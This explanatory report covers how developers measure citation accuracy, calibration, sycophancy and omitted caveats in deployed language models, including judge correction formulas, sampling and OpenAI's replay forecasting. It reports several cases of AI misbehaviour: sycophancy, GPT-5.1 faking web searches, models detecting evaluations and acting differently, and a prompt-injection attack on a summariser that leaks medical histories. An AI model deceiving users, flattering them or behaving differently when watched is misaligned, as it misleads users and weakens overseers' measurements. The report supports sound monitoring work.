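# Monitoring Released Language Models for Citation Accuracy, Calibration, Sycophancy and Omitted Caveats

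## Why check a model's honesty after it has been released?

A language model is a computer program that writes answers to questions in ordinary language after training on very large amounts of text. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their models before releasing them, and monitoring is the measurement that continues after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, uses the term for any type of measurement of a system already in operation. Monitoring can cover speed, security or legal compliance, as well as honesty, which is harder to measure. Even without any intention to deceive, an answer can mislead its reader in four ways that a developer could try to count: it can cite sources that do not support it, sound surer than it should, tell the user what the user wants to hear,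 or leave out a warning that matters.

### Four failures in one answer

In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that she has felt low for some weeks and takes no medicine except the contraceptive pill. She plans to start St John's wort, a herbal remedy for low mood, because she would rather not bother her doctor, and she asks whether it is safe. The chatbot replies that St John's wort is definitely safe for healthy adults, links to a clinical trial as proof, and praises her plan as a sensible way to take charge of her health. The trial exists, but it measured only mood and did not report side effects. The reply also leaves out what she most needed to know, which is that St John's wort speeds up the body's breakdown of contraceptive hormones, so the pill may stop working.

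*Citation accuracy* is the degree to which cited sources exist and support the statements attached to them. In the example, the link works, but the linked page contains nothing about safety. This would be a citation failure even if St John's wort were safe for everyone, because the source would still be irrelevant to the statement. A false statement with no source is a factual error rather than a citation failure.

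*Calibration* is the match between how confident a model's answers are and how often they are right. If a model answers a hundred questions with "definitely" and gets seventy right, it is overconfident on all hundred, including the seventy it got right. Detecting poor calibration therefore requires checking many answers, whereas a factual error can be found in a single one.

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with or praising users more than the facts or the merits support. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of it. Agreement is not a fault in itself, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement, meaning endorsement where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. The same praise would have been harmless if the woman had written that she would ask a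 pharmacist first.

An *omitted caveat* is a missing limit, risk or exception that would change what a reasonable user does with the answer, such as St John's wort's interaction with the pill. Suppose the chatbot had dropped the link and the praise and written only that most healthy adults tolerate St John's wort well. That would be true, but the woman could still become pregnant. An omission is *systematic* when the same kind of information goes missing repeatedly, in a pattern tied to a topic, user group, interest or model version.

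Accurate answers can still be incomplete. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* reports median completeness of 61.1 percent for Microsoft's Copilot and 73.8 percent for Google's Gemini. For both chatbots, the answers to the question about precautions were the least complete and the most accurate. A reviewer who checked only the accuracy of what the chatbots wrote would have rated those answers highest. Giving a model better sources does not necessarily make its answers more complete. *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model* covers a model tied to a curated database on herbs and supplements. The model's answers were more correct and more concise than those of nine general-purpose models, but slightly less complete.

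The four failures can overlap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list omitting relevant concerns as a form of sycophancy, so the missing interaction in the example could count as either sycophancy or an omitted caveat. Adding up the four separate rates will therefore count some answers twice.

A real study tested exchanges much like the invented one. In 2023 Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine*, asked Copilot in each of its three modes whether 30 supplements work against six common conditions. Of the 540 answers, 54 contained at least one citation that did not support the claim, and only 262 advised the reader to consult a health professional. Physicians judged 361 of the answers wrong on the evidence. Copilot has changed a great deal since, so these rates are out of date, but they still show how much a check on citations alone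 can miss. At least 307 of the 361 wrong answers had no citation failure of this kind and would have passed such a check.

### What changes after a launch

A released model is one that people outside the company can use, usually through a product such as ChatGPT. The model itself is a very large file of numbers produced by training. That file stays fixed until the developer replaces it, but the rest of the product keeps changing. A system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation, shapes the tone and length of answers. A memory feature adds notes on the user from earlier chats, and search tools add text from the web. A change to any of these can change the answers without a new launch.

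In April 2026, after weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming product, asking for final responses of at most 100 words unless the task required more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one test in a broader set then showed a 3 percent drop, and the company removed the line four days after adding it. Those tests measured the quality of the work. A word limit could plausibly also make the model omit warnings, which a coding test would not show. Two other changes that spring, a lower default for reasoning effort and a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, affected different users on different dates, which made the decline hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in complaints.

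OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list similar events. In January 2026 the company changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant through its system prompt and accidentally shortened the longer of the thinking times that users of GPT-5.2 Thinking could choose. An update to GPT-5.3 Instant in March was meant to reduce unnecessary caveats, but a developer would have to monitor the model to find out whether the update also removed necessary ones. Monitoring has caught a bad update before. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model within a week, after automated tools detected a rise in flagged content.

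Memory can matter as much as the system prompt. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of a synthetic user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 to 21.4 points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found large increases with some models and no significant change with GPT 5.1.

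Companies sometimes change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. ChatGPT's default model became GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, 2026), and free accounts moved to GPT-6 Luna in October (OpenAI, *ChatGPT release notes*). Old conversations can carry over to newer models (OpenAI, *What to expect when models change*), so the woman in the example could return to the same chat and get her next answer from a different model.

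All these changes occur together in *production traffic*, the real conversations that users have with a released model. In practice, a developer studies only part of it. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after identifying details had been automatically removed. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded business accounts, temporary chats and anything with an attached file.

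### Why tests before release fall short

Test prompts differ from what people actually write, often on purpose. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a health audit that tested February 2025 models with questions meant to steer them toward misinformation. HealthDay reports that 49.6 percent of the answers were problematic. The New Daily (2026) points out that this figure probably overstates the error rate under neutral wording, but adds that most people do not word their health questions carefully either. The audit therefore does not show how often an ordinary user gets a bad answer. Tests can also make models look better than they are, and Jain and colleagues warn that those with no conversation history may understate sycophancy.

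OpenAI has checked how well its hard prompts predict models' behavior after release. These prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, so they ought to be among the better tests. Williams and colleagues looked at kinds of disallowed content, such as sexual material, whose rate in production traffic had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The hard prompts correctly predicted the direction of change in 7 of 13 cases, which is about the rate expected by chance.

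Measuring a new kind of misbehaviour also takes a new test, and the developer must first know which harm to measure, as OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out. "Calculator hacking" is one example. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this small deception the only significant new misalignment they know of in ChatGPT traffic across the releases they studied. With GPT-5.4, it appeared in about 35 of every 100,000 answers. Omissions are even harder to test for, because no test writer can list in advance every fact that an answer might leave out.

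Another reason is that many models can tell a test from real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations, it classed 98.9 to 100 percent of those from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real ones. The tests were recognizable from ordinary details, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found the ability in all 12 models they examined. They measured how often a model rated a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

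It is less clear whether recognising a test changes what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence on both sides. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that an open-weight model's stated suspicion of a test had little effect on its behaviour, while Aranguri and Bloom found that such suspicion was associated with safer behaviour across models and raised the refusal rate of one, Kimi K2.5. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24 percent of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39 percent of the rest. But in another episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a test, then carried out the hazardous task anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that at least one outside evaluator declined to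 issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

Most of this evidence concerns refusals and dangerous actions. It does not establish whether a model adds a warning it would otherwise omit when it suspects a test. A developer can get a usable rate of omitted warnings from production traffic without answering that question.

Tests before release still have one clear advantage in that they can find rare and severe failures. OpenAI has tried *replay*, in which a model is given the opening of a real past conversation and writes the next answer. It does not expect this method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. To test for rarer behaviour, developers still need deliberately hard prompts.

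### Counting with a judge

No team can read a million conversations, so most of the reading is done by a *judge*, a second language model that labels another model's answers using written criteria. For supplement questions, the criteria might include missing drug interactions. A *flag* is the judge's verdict that an answer contains a failure described in the criteria, for example that the reply about St John's wort omits the herb's effect on the contraceptive pill.

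Suppose that a developer draws 1,000 answers about supplements from production traffic, and that 50 of them really do omit an important caveat.

- *Prevalence* is the true share of answers in production traffic that contain the failure. If the sample is representative, it is about 5 percent.
- The *detection rate*, also called sensitivity, is the share of answers with the failure that the judge flags. If the judge flags 40 of the 50, it is 80 percent.
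- The *false-alarm rate*, or one minus specificity, is the share of sound answers that the judge flags. If the judge flags 95 of the other 950, it is 10 percent.

This judge raises 135 flags, about 70 percent of which are wrong. A developer who counted them all as failures would report a failure rate of 13.5 percent, when the true rate is 5 percent.

A judge's overall agreement with people is a separate measure that can hide all of this. The judge that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built matched the majority of human labels on 275 of 299 answers, a respectable 92 percent. But among the 1,000 supplement answers, a judge that never raised a flag would agree with a perfect human reader 95 percent of the time without detecting any of the flawed answers.

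### What a checker needs

We can measure these rates only if someone can tell which answers contain the failure. Some failures are harder to identify than others, so it makes sense to start with citations, the easiest to check, and finish with omissions, the hardest.

To check a citation, the checker needs a source they can open. Anyone who reads the trial the chatbot linked to can see that it contains nothing about side effects, even if they know nothing about herbs. To check calibration, the checker needs correct answers to a whole batch of questions, and for much of what people ask, nobody has one readily available. To check sycophancy, the checker has to judge both whether the user was right and what the user wanted to hear, which many users don't make as plain as the woman did.

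To detect an omission, a checker needs a list of what the answer should have contained. Writing that list for the invented exchange requires knowing some pharmacology, noticing that the woman mentioned the pill, and deciding which of the many true facts about St John's wort would change what she does. The ranking is rough, since a citation to a 300-page report can take longer to check than an obvious gap in a short answer. But a faulty citation gives the checker a link to follow, while a checker who doesn't know that St John's wort interacts with the pill won't notice that the reply leaves this out.

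## How do real conversations become a failure rate that can be trusted?

The judge in the supplement example flagged 13.5 percent of answers, but only 5 percent had omitted an important caveat. A developer who knows how often the judge is wrong can use a short formula to calculate the true rate from the flagged rate. The result applies only to the kinds of conversations sampled, and companies exclude much of their traffic before counting.

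### Which conversations a developer can use

Privacy settings and customer contracts prevent much of the traffic from being studied. Williams and colleagues left out conversations from people who had opted out, business accounts and OpenAI's own employees, as well as Temporary Chats and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the API, which other companies use to build products on the model. They also left out conversations with attached files, because the processing software could not yet handle them. The study covered only the Thinking models, so its rates do not apply to the Instant ones.

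Anthropic has similar rules, which depend on the type of account and chat. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lets people on the Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether the company may use their chats to improve its models. This choice does not apply to business, government, education or API customers, who have separate terms. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the company does not use Incognito chats to improve Claude, but it may analyse chats that its systems flag for safety review. Some business customers have zero data retention, so Anthropic keeps no copy of their conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces a system that stores such data in cloud infrastructure under the customer's control. The system is meant to detect misuse, and using it to count omitted caveats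 would presumably need each customer's agreement.

No published figures show which way these exclusions push a failure rate, so a developer has to reason from what is missing.

- **Temporary and Incognito chats** probably matter most for omissions. People have more reason to hide a question about contraception or debt than one about a recipe, and a missing warning does more harm there. Leaving these chats out is likely to make the measured rate too low.
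- **People who opt out** may ask different questions from people who don't, but the direction of the error is anyone's guess.
- **File attachments** include contracts and lab results. Without them, the sample lacks most cases where the model drops a caveat that stood in the user's own document.
- **API traffic** runs under other companies' system prompts, which can add warnings or suppress them. A rate from ChatGPT is weak evidence about a pharmacy's chatbot built on the same model.
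- **Enterprise and Codex traffic** is mostly professional work, so the remaining sample overstates the weight of personal questions.
- **Employees** often test a model rather than use it, and dropping them probably improves the estimate.

Suppose a developer measures a 5 percent failure rate in the 70 percent of traffic it can use. If the model fails twice as often in the other 30 percent, the overall rate is 6.5 percent. If the developer assumes nothing about the excluded traffic, the overall rate could be anywhere from 3.5 to 33.5 percent. It is safer for the developer to report the rate only for the traffic it sampled, as Williams and colleagues do with their figures.

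Conversations that users send in through feedback buttons are easier to obtain. When someone clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a Claude answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years. But these conversations are not a random sample, because people click when they have noticed something. Users will complain about dead links, but mostly not about warnings they don't notice are missing. The woman who asked about St John's wort had no reason to complain, and she might well have clicked thumbs up because the answer praised her. Collecting more of them does not remove this bias, since the share of failures among them depends on what makes people click.

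### Removing identities

Automatically removing identifying details, as OpenAI does, protects users but could distort the measurement. A filter that deletes a patient's age or the name of a rare disease may delete the detail that made a warning necessary, and the judge will then pass an answer it should have flagged. The developer also needs to keep a random code for each user so it can still tell which answers went to the same person.

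Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, lets Anthropic staff study traffic without reading it. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how it works.

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
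3. The tool discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

Staff see the surviving summaries and the counts. Anthropic says the tool doesn't give its employees access to raw conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, so price is a minor obstacle.

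The privacy protection has no mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues found no private data in the final groups when they audited 5,000 conversations. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the tool using synthetic medical chats. Their attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and plants enough similar chats to form a group with the target's. The planted chats contain instructions that make the summarising model reveal the illness. The attack recovered the medical history from up to 65 percent of the target chats, and almost none of its high-confidence answers were wrong.

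Anthropic considers this attack impractical on the live system, because an attacker would not know the sampling dates and most planted chats would never enter the sample. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from published summaries and failed. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not cover people close to a study who know its design and plant chats in advance. A judge that measures failures has a related weakness, because it also reads text written by users, which can contain instructions.

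The tool was originally tested on sorting conversations by topic. It assigned 94 percent of 19,476 synthetic chats to the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against citing that accuracy for questions about the model's behaviour, such as whether it is honest, which the original tests did not cover. The appendix also explains that if a question asks for a flaw in every conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing notable", the tool will report one every time. The summaries can then make the flaw sound worse, for example by describing agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Anthropic therefore recommends fixed categories for estimating how common something is, and open-ended groups for seeing what each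 category contains.

Badly worded questions are hard to catch when nobody can look at the conversations. For a pilot, Anthropic had outside researchers try their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the results with the text. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of an Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected a wording error.

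### Drawing the sample

A developer first has to decide whether to count answers or conversations. Williams and colleagues report failures per 100,000 answers, while Anthropic's tool counts conversations, and the two units can give very different figures for the same behaviour. If each answer has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, almost 10 percent of ten-answer conversations will contain at least one failure.

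Answers to the same person tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent answers. Someone who asks about the same medicine every evening may get the same incomplete reply each time. The usual adjustment is to divide the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of answers per user and *r* is the correlation between answers to the same user. With 1,000 answers to 200 users, five each, and a correlation of 0.3, the sample is about as informative as 455 independent answers.

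One solution is to keep a single conversation per user. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million Claude.ai conversations and filtered for unique users, which left about 639,000. Filtering this way also changes what the rate measures, because each user counts equally, however often they chat. A developer who wants the share of all answers that fail can instead keep every conversation and calculate the margin of error by resampling users, with all of their answers, rather than individual answers.

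A uniform sample may include too few answers on risky topics. If questions about medicines make up 2 percent of traffic, a random sample of 10,000 answers will include only about 200 on medicines. *Stratified sampling* divides the traffic into groups and samples each group separately. A developer might take 2,000 answers about medicines and 2,000 about everything else, and find failure rates of 10 percent and 1 percent. The overall rate is the sum of each group's rate multiplied by its share of traffic: 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.18%. Pooling the 4,000 answers without this weighting would give 5.5 percent, nearly five times as high. Williams and colleagues suggest a version of this method for failures too rare to appear in a million conversations.

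When a sample contains no failures, the true rate may still be above zero, and the *rule of three* gives an upper limit for it. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent answers is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a developer who finds no failures in 1,000 answers can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.3 percent.

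The rule assumes that the checker would recognise any failure. If a judge that detects 80 percent of failures raises no flags, the limit rises to 3/(0.8 × 1,000), or about 0.38 percent. If the judge detects only 30 percent, which is plausible for omissions, the limit rises to 1 percent.

Looking for failures that nobody has defined yet takes even more data. With about 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.0004 percent. Williams and colleagues set their limit nearly seven times higher, at about 0.003 percent, because they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds.

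### Checking the judge against people

The developer learns how often a judge errs by comparing the judge's labels with human labels for the same set of answers. The developer needs the judge's detection rate and false-alarm rate separately.

The false-alarm rate takes little work to measure because sound answers are plentiful. The detection rate takes much more, because the judge's misses are among the answers it did not flag. In the supplement example, 10 of the 865 unflagged answers contained the failure, so a person would have to read about 86 of them to find each miss. A developer who had people check only the 135 flagged answers would confirm 40 failures but find none of the 10 that the judge missed.

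Privacy rules make this harder still. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. Staff checked a small subset of its verdicts by hand, but only on conversations that users had shared through the feedback button. Failures that users notice may also be easier for a judge to detect. Suppose a judge detects 90 percent of the failures in feedback conversations but only 60 percent of those in ordinary traffic, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent in both. If the true failure rate in ordinary traffic is 6 percent, a developer who corrects the judge's results using the error rates from feedback conversations will estimate 3.9 percent.

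A better set would come from randomly chosen conversations whose users had agreed to let people read them. Volunteers still differ from other users, but they would not have picked the conversations because of the answers. The people who label the conversations also need a rule for settling disagreements, because every later step relies on their labels being correct.

### Correcting the flag rate

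A judge's flags include real failures that it catches and sound answers that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Sensitivity is the detection rate, and specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. Solving for prevalence gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

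*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives an equivalent formula, which subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flag rate, then divides the result by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. For the supplement judge, this is (13.5 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 5 percent, which matches the true rate.

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10 percent of answers, the corrected prevalence is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7 percent. If the specificity is really 0.92, the same flag rate gives 0.02 / 0.72, or 2.8 percent. This three-point drop in specificity cuts the estimate by more than half. At a specificity of 0.90, false alarms account for every flag and the estimate is zero.

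Few developers could rule out an error of three points in the judge's specificity, the share of sound answers it passes. If people label 200 answers as sound and the judge passes 95 percent of them, the 95 percent margin of error is about three points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that takes this into account. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is

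[*F*(1 − *F*)/*n* + (1 − *P*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *P*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

Here *F* is the flag rate among *n* judged answers, *P* is the corrected prevalence, and *Se* and *Sp* are sensitivity and specificity. People have labelled *m*₀ answers as sound and *m*₁ as having the failure. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

With 10,000 answers scored by the judge and human labels on 200 sound answers and 50 failures, the estimated failure rate of 6.7 percent has a margin of error of 4.0 percentage points either way. Having the judge score a million answers narrows the margin only to 3.9 points, while labelling 1,000 sound answers instead of 200 narrows it to 2.1. Money is therefore much better spent here on human labels than on more judge verdicts.

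Doing without the judge may even be better. If people labelled 250 randomly chosen answers and reported the share that failed, the margin of error would be about 3.1 percentage points. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. None of the seven gave a more precise corrected estimate than the same number of human labels used alone. On an easier benchmark, even a small judge model gave a more precise estimate than the labels alone. The correction works best when the judge is accurate and the rate being estimated is near 50 percent, but the failures that a developer monitors are usually much rarer.

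Measuring very low rates requires an almost perfect judge. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002 percent. If that is a share of the whole sample, it comes to about five conversations, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.0006 to 0.005 percent. A classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 50,000 would produce the same figure even if no requests broke the rules.

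Williams and colleagues also report the rates at which their judges flagged answers without applying this correction, and many of those rates are a few dozen per 100,000 answers. They can still show whether a behaviour became more common if the false-alarm rate stayed the same, but they are less reliable as estimates of how common it is.

A published rate should therefore come with the raw flag rate, the judge's false positive and false negative rates, the number of human labels and an uncertainty interval. No trusted standard requires this. A participant at one of the workshops behind the NIST report by Rao and colleagues complained that uncertainty in monitoring is "underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

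### Combining many judge labels with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. People label a small random sample, and the judge labels both that sample and a much larger one from the same traffic. The estimate is

human failure rate in the small sample + λ × (flag rate in the large sample − flag rate in the small sample)

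Suppose people find failures in 20 of 250 answers, or 8 percent. The judge flags 12 percent of those 250, but only 10 percent of 10,000 answers from the same traffic. The small sample seems to contain slightly more than its share of bad answers, so the estimate should come down. The size of the correction is scaled by λ. In the original method λ is 1, which gives 8 + (10 − 12) = 6 percent. A later version, PPI++, chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. A λ of 0.5 would give 7 percent. If the judge is useless, λ falls towards zero and the estimate depends only on the human labels.

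With the judge from the worked example, PPI++ would reduce the margin with 250 human labels from 3.1 points to about 2.4, roughly what 400 human labels would give on their own. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds PPI++ more precise than Rogan-Gladen. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that PPI++ also works better with a weak judge.

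Prediction-powered inference requires the human-labelled answers to be a random sample of the traffic being measured. Lee and colleagues simulated a model that was right half the time, and varied its accuracy in the human-labelled set from 25 to 75 percent. Prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two accuracies differed, but Rogan-Gladen was not, because it needs only the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets. So a developer that can get random conversations labelled should use PPI++. One that has only feedback conversations, or labels from an earlier month, is better off with Rogan-Gladen, but must assume that the judge's error rates are the same on both kinds of traffic.

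### When the rate moves

A developer that repeats the measurement every week will see the rate change, often for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a shift in the mix of topics. Suppose that 10 percent of health answers fail and 1 percent of all others do. If health questions grow from 10 to 20 percent of traffic, the overall rate rises from 1.9 to 2.8 percent, even though the model is no worse. Such shifts are common. In October 2026, Anthropic estimated that political and social topics made up 5.75 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai and expected the share to grow before the election. The developer can correct for these shifts by calculating the rate within each topic and combining the results using the same topic shares every week.

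Changing the judge can move the rate much further. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), three small open models labeled the same medical answers, including for whether each answer told the patient to seek medical care. Llama labeled nearly all of them as doing so and OLMo was much stricter, so the two agreed on only 16 percent. A developer that replaced Llama with OLMo as its judge would have seen the measured rate of recommending medical care fall sharply, even though the answers were the same. Across all the paper's comparisons, the average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.118. Larger judges may well agree more often.

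To prevent this, a developer can freeze the judge, keeping the same model version, instructions and settings. Williams and colleagues fixed the instructions for each kind of misbehaviour in advance and used the same ones before and after release. The developer can also keep a fixed reference set of a few hundred answers that people have already labelled, and run the judge on it every week. If the verdicts on those answers change by more than the judge's usual variation between runs, the judge has changed. When the company behind the judge model retires it, the developer can run the old and new judges side by side on the same traffic and measure the new one's error rates before switching.

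A frozen judge can still become less accurate when a new model writes differently. For example, two model versions might both omit a caveat in 5 percent of answers. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 on both, but its specificity is 0.95 on the old model and 0.92 on the new one, perhaps because the new model words its warnings more briefly. The flag rate then rises from 8.75 to 11.6 percent. If the developer corrects both figures using the judge's error rates on the old model, it will report that omissions rose from 5 to 8.8 percent.

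Fiedler found a real case of this kind, using biology exam questions. One judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 on answers from Google's Gemma 3, barely better than guessing, and to 1.38 on answers from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates could make the better model look clearly worse. In his simulations, when the judge's accuracy differed enough between models, the corrected comparison was less accurate than one based on the raw flags. He recommends measuring the judge's accuracy on each model separately before reusing any labels.

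| What changed | Judge's verdicts on the fixed reference set | Flag rates within each topic |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of topics | Same | Same |
| The judge | Different | Usually different |
| How often the model fails | Same | Different |
| How often the judge errs on the new model's answers | Same | Different |

As the table shows, these checks cannot establish whether the new model is worse or the judge is misjudging its answers. People have to label some of those answers to find out.

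Even with all of this in place, some variation in the failure rate is normal. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and found that the typical rate varied more within the life of one model than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of that variation. Differences between models tended to be larger than the variation within a model only for the kinds of misbehaviour that varied most. A developer that compares one week before a launch with one week after it could therefore easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model. It needs several weeks of data on each side of the launch and a record of every change to the system prompt during that period.

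## Can replaying old conversations show how a new model will behave?

Replaying old conversations with a new model can give an estimate of its behavior before launch. A developer that only compares live traffic before and after launch would learn that a new model is worse after people had already used it for weeks. In June 2026 OpenAI published a replay method called Deployment Simulation and compared its forecasts with how the models behaved after release.

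### How a simulated launch works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps.

1. The developer picks user messages at random from the current model's recent traffic. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next answer, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
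4. The developer adds any important finds to its list and freezes a judge's instructions for each item. The share of replayed answers that the judge flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge labels real answers from the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

The same judge produces both rates, so a forecast can match the outcome even if many of its flags are wrong. The comparison tests only whether replays resemble live traffic.

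The study covers GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It uses about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of the others, after the exclusions described earlier. GPT-5 was used only as a source of conversations, so the study makes forecasts for the other three launches, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each. The judge was GPT-5 Thinking. For deceptive misbehaviour, it could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

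The GPT-5.4 forecasts were the only ones OpenAI made before seeing the outcomes. It registered a first set before that model's release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a revised set on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, the team corrected two errors in the figures it compared the forecasts with, and both corrections made replay look worse. OpenAI's shorter summary describes the forecasts simply as pre-registered.

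### How close the forecasts came

The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 per 100,000 answers, the forecast would have been about 15 or 6.7. Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation with the real rates was 0.91 on a log scale, which compares rates by their ratios. A high correlation is easy to get here because some misbehaviours are about a hundred times as common as others whichever model is in use. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation for GPT-5.4 was 0.88 using the forecasts and 0.87 using GPT-5.2's rates unchanged.

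Predicting the direction of a change is a harder test. For the 13 large changes in disallowed content, replay was right 12 times and OpenAI's hard prompts were right 7 times. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties on extremist content, which the prompts had not drawn from either model. Williams and colleagues counted these ties as errors. With small changes included, replay was right 20 times out of 27 and the hard prompts 16 times.

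Overall, replay did not beat the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay did better on 11 of the 20 categories. Williams and colleagues also used a combined score, based on how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were true. On average, replay scored slightly worse than the no-change forecast, and a test found no evidence of an overall improvement (p = 0.66).

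They offer two explanations. Many rates barely moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a forecast of no change, and the simulation adds a bias that matters most when rates change little. Where rates did change by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was more accurate than the no-change forecast in 8 of 11 categories. But a developer can't identify those categories before release. It can only look for large changes in the forecast, some of which will be simulation errors.

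The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, the fake searches that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so OpenAI would have expected the rate to fall sharply, but it more than tripled.

The audit for new failures did better with the same behaviour, calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues found that auditing replayed GPT-5.1 answers would have revealed it before the model's release. They ran this test after the release, when they already knew about the problem, and call the evidence limited because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

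### Which of the four failures OpenAI tracked

The 20 categories do not include citation accuracy, sycophancy or omitted caveats. They cover calibration only in part, through a category called Conceals Uncertainty. The table shows the closest matches, with rates per 100,000 answers.

| Category | What the judge looks for | Closest failure | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
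|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceals Uncertainty | Uncertain or incomplete information presented as certain or complete | Calibration, omitted caveats | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
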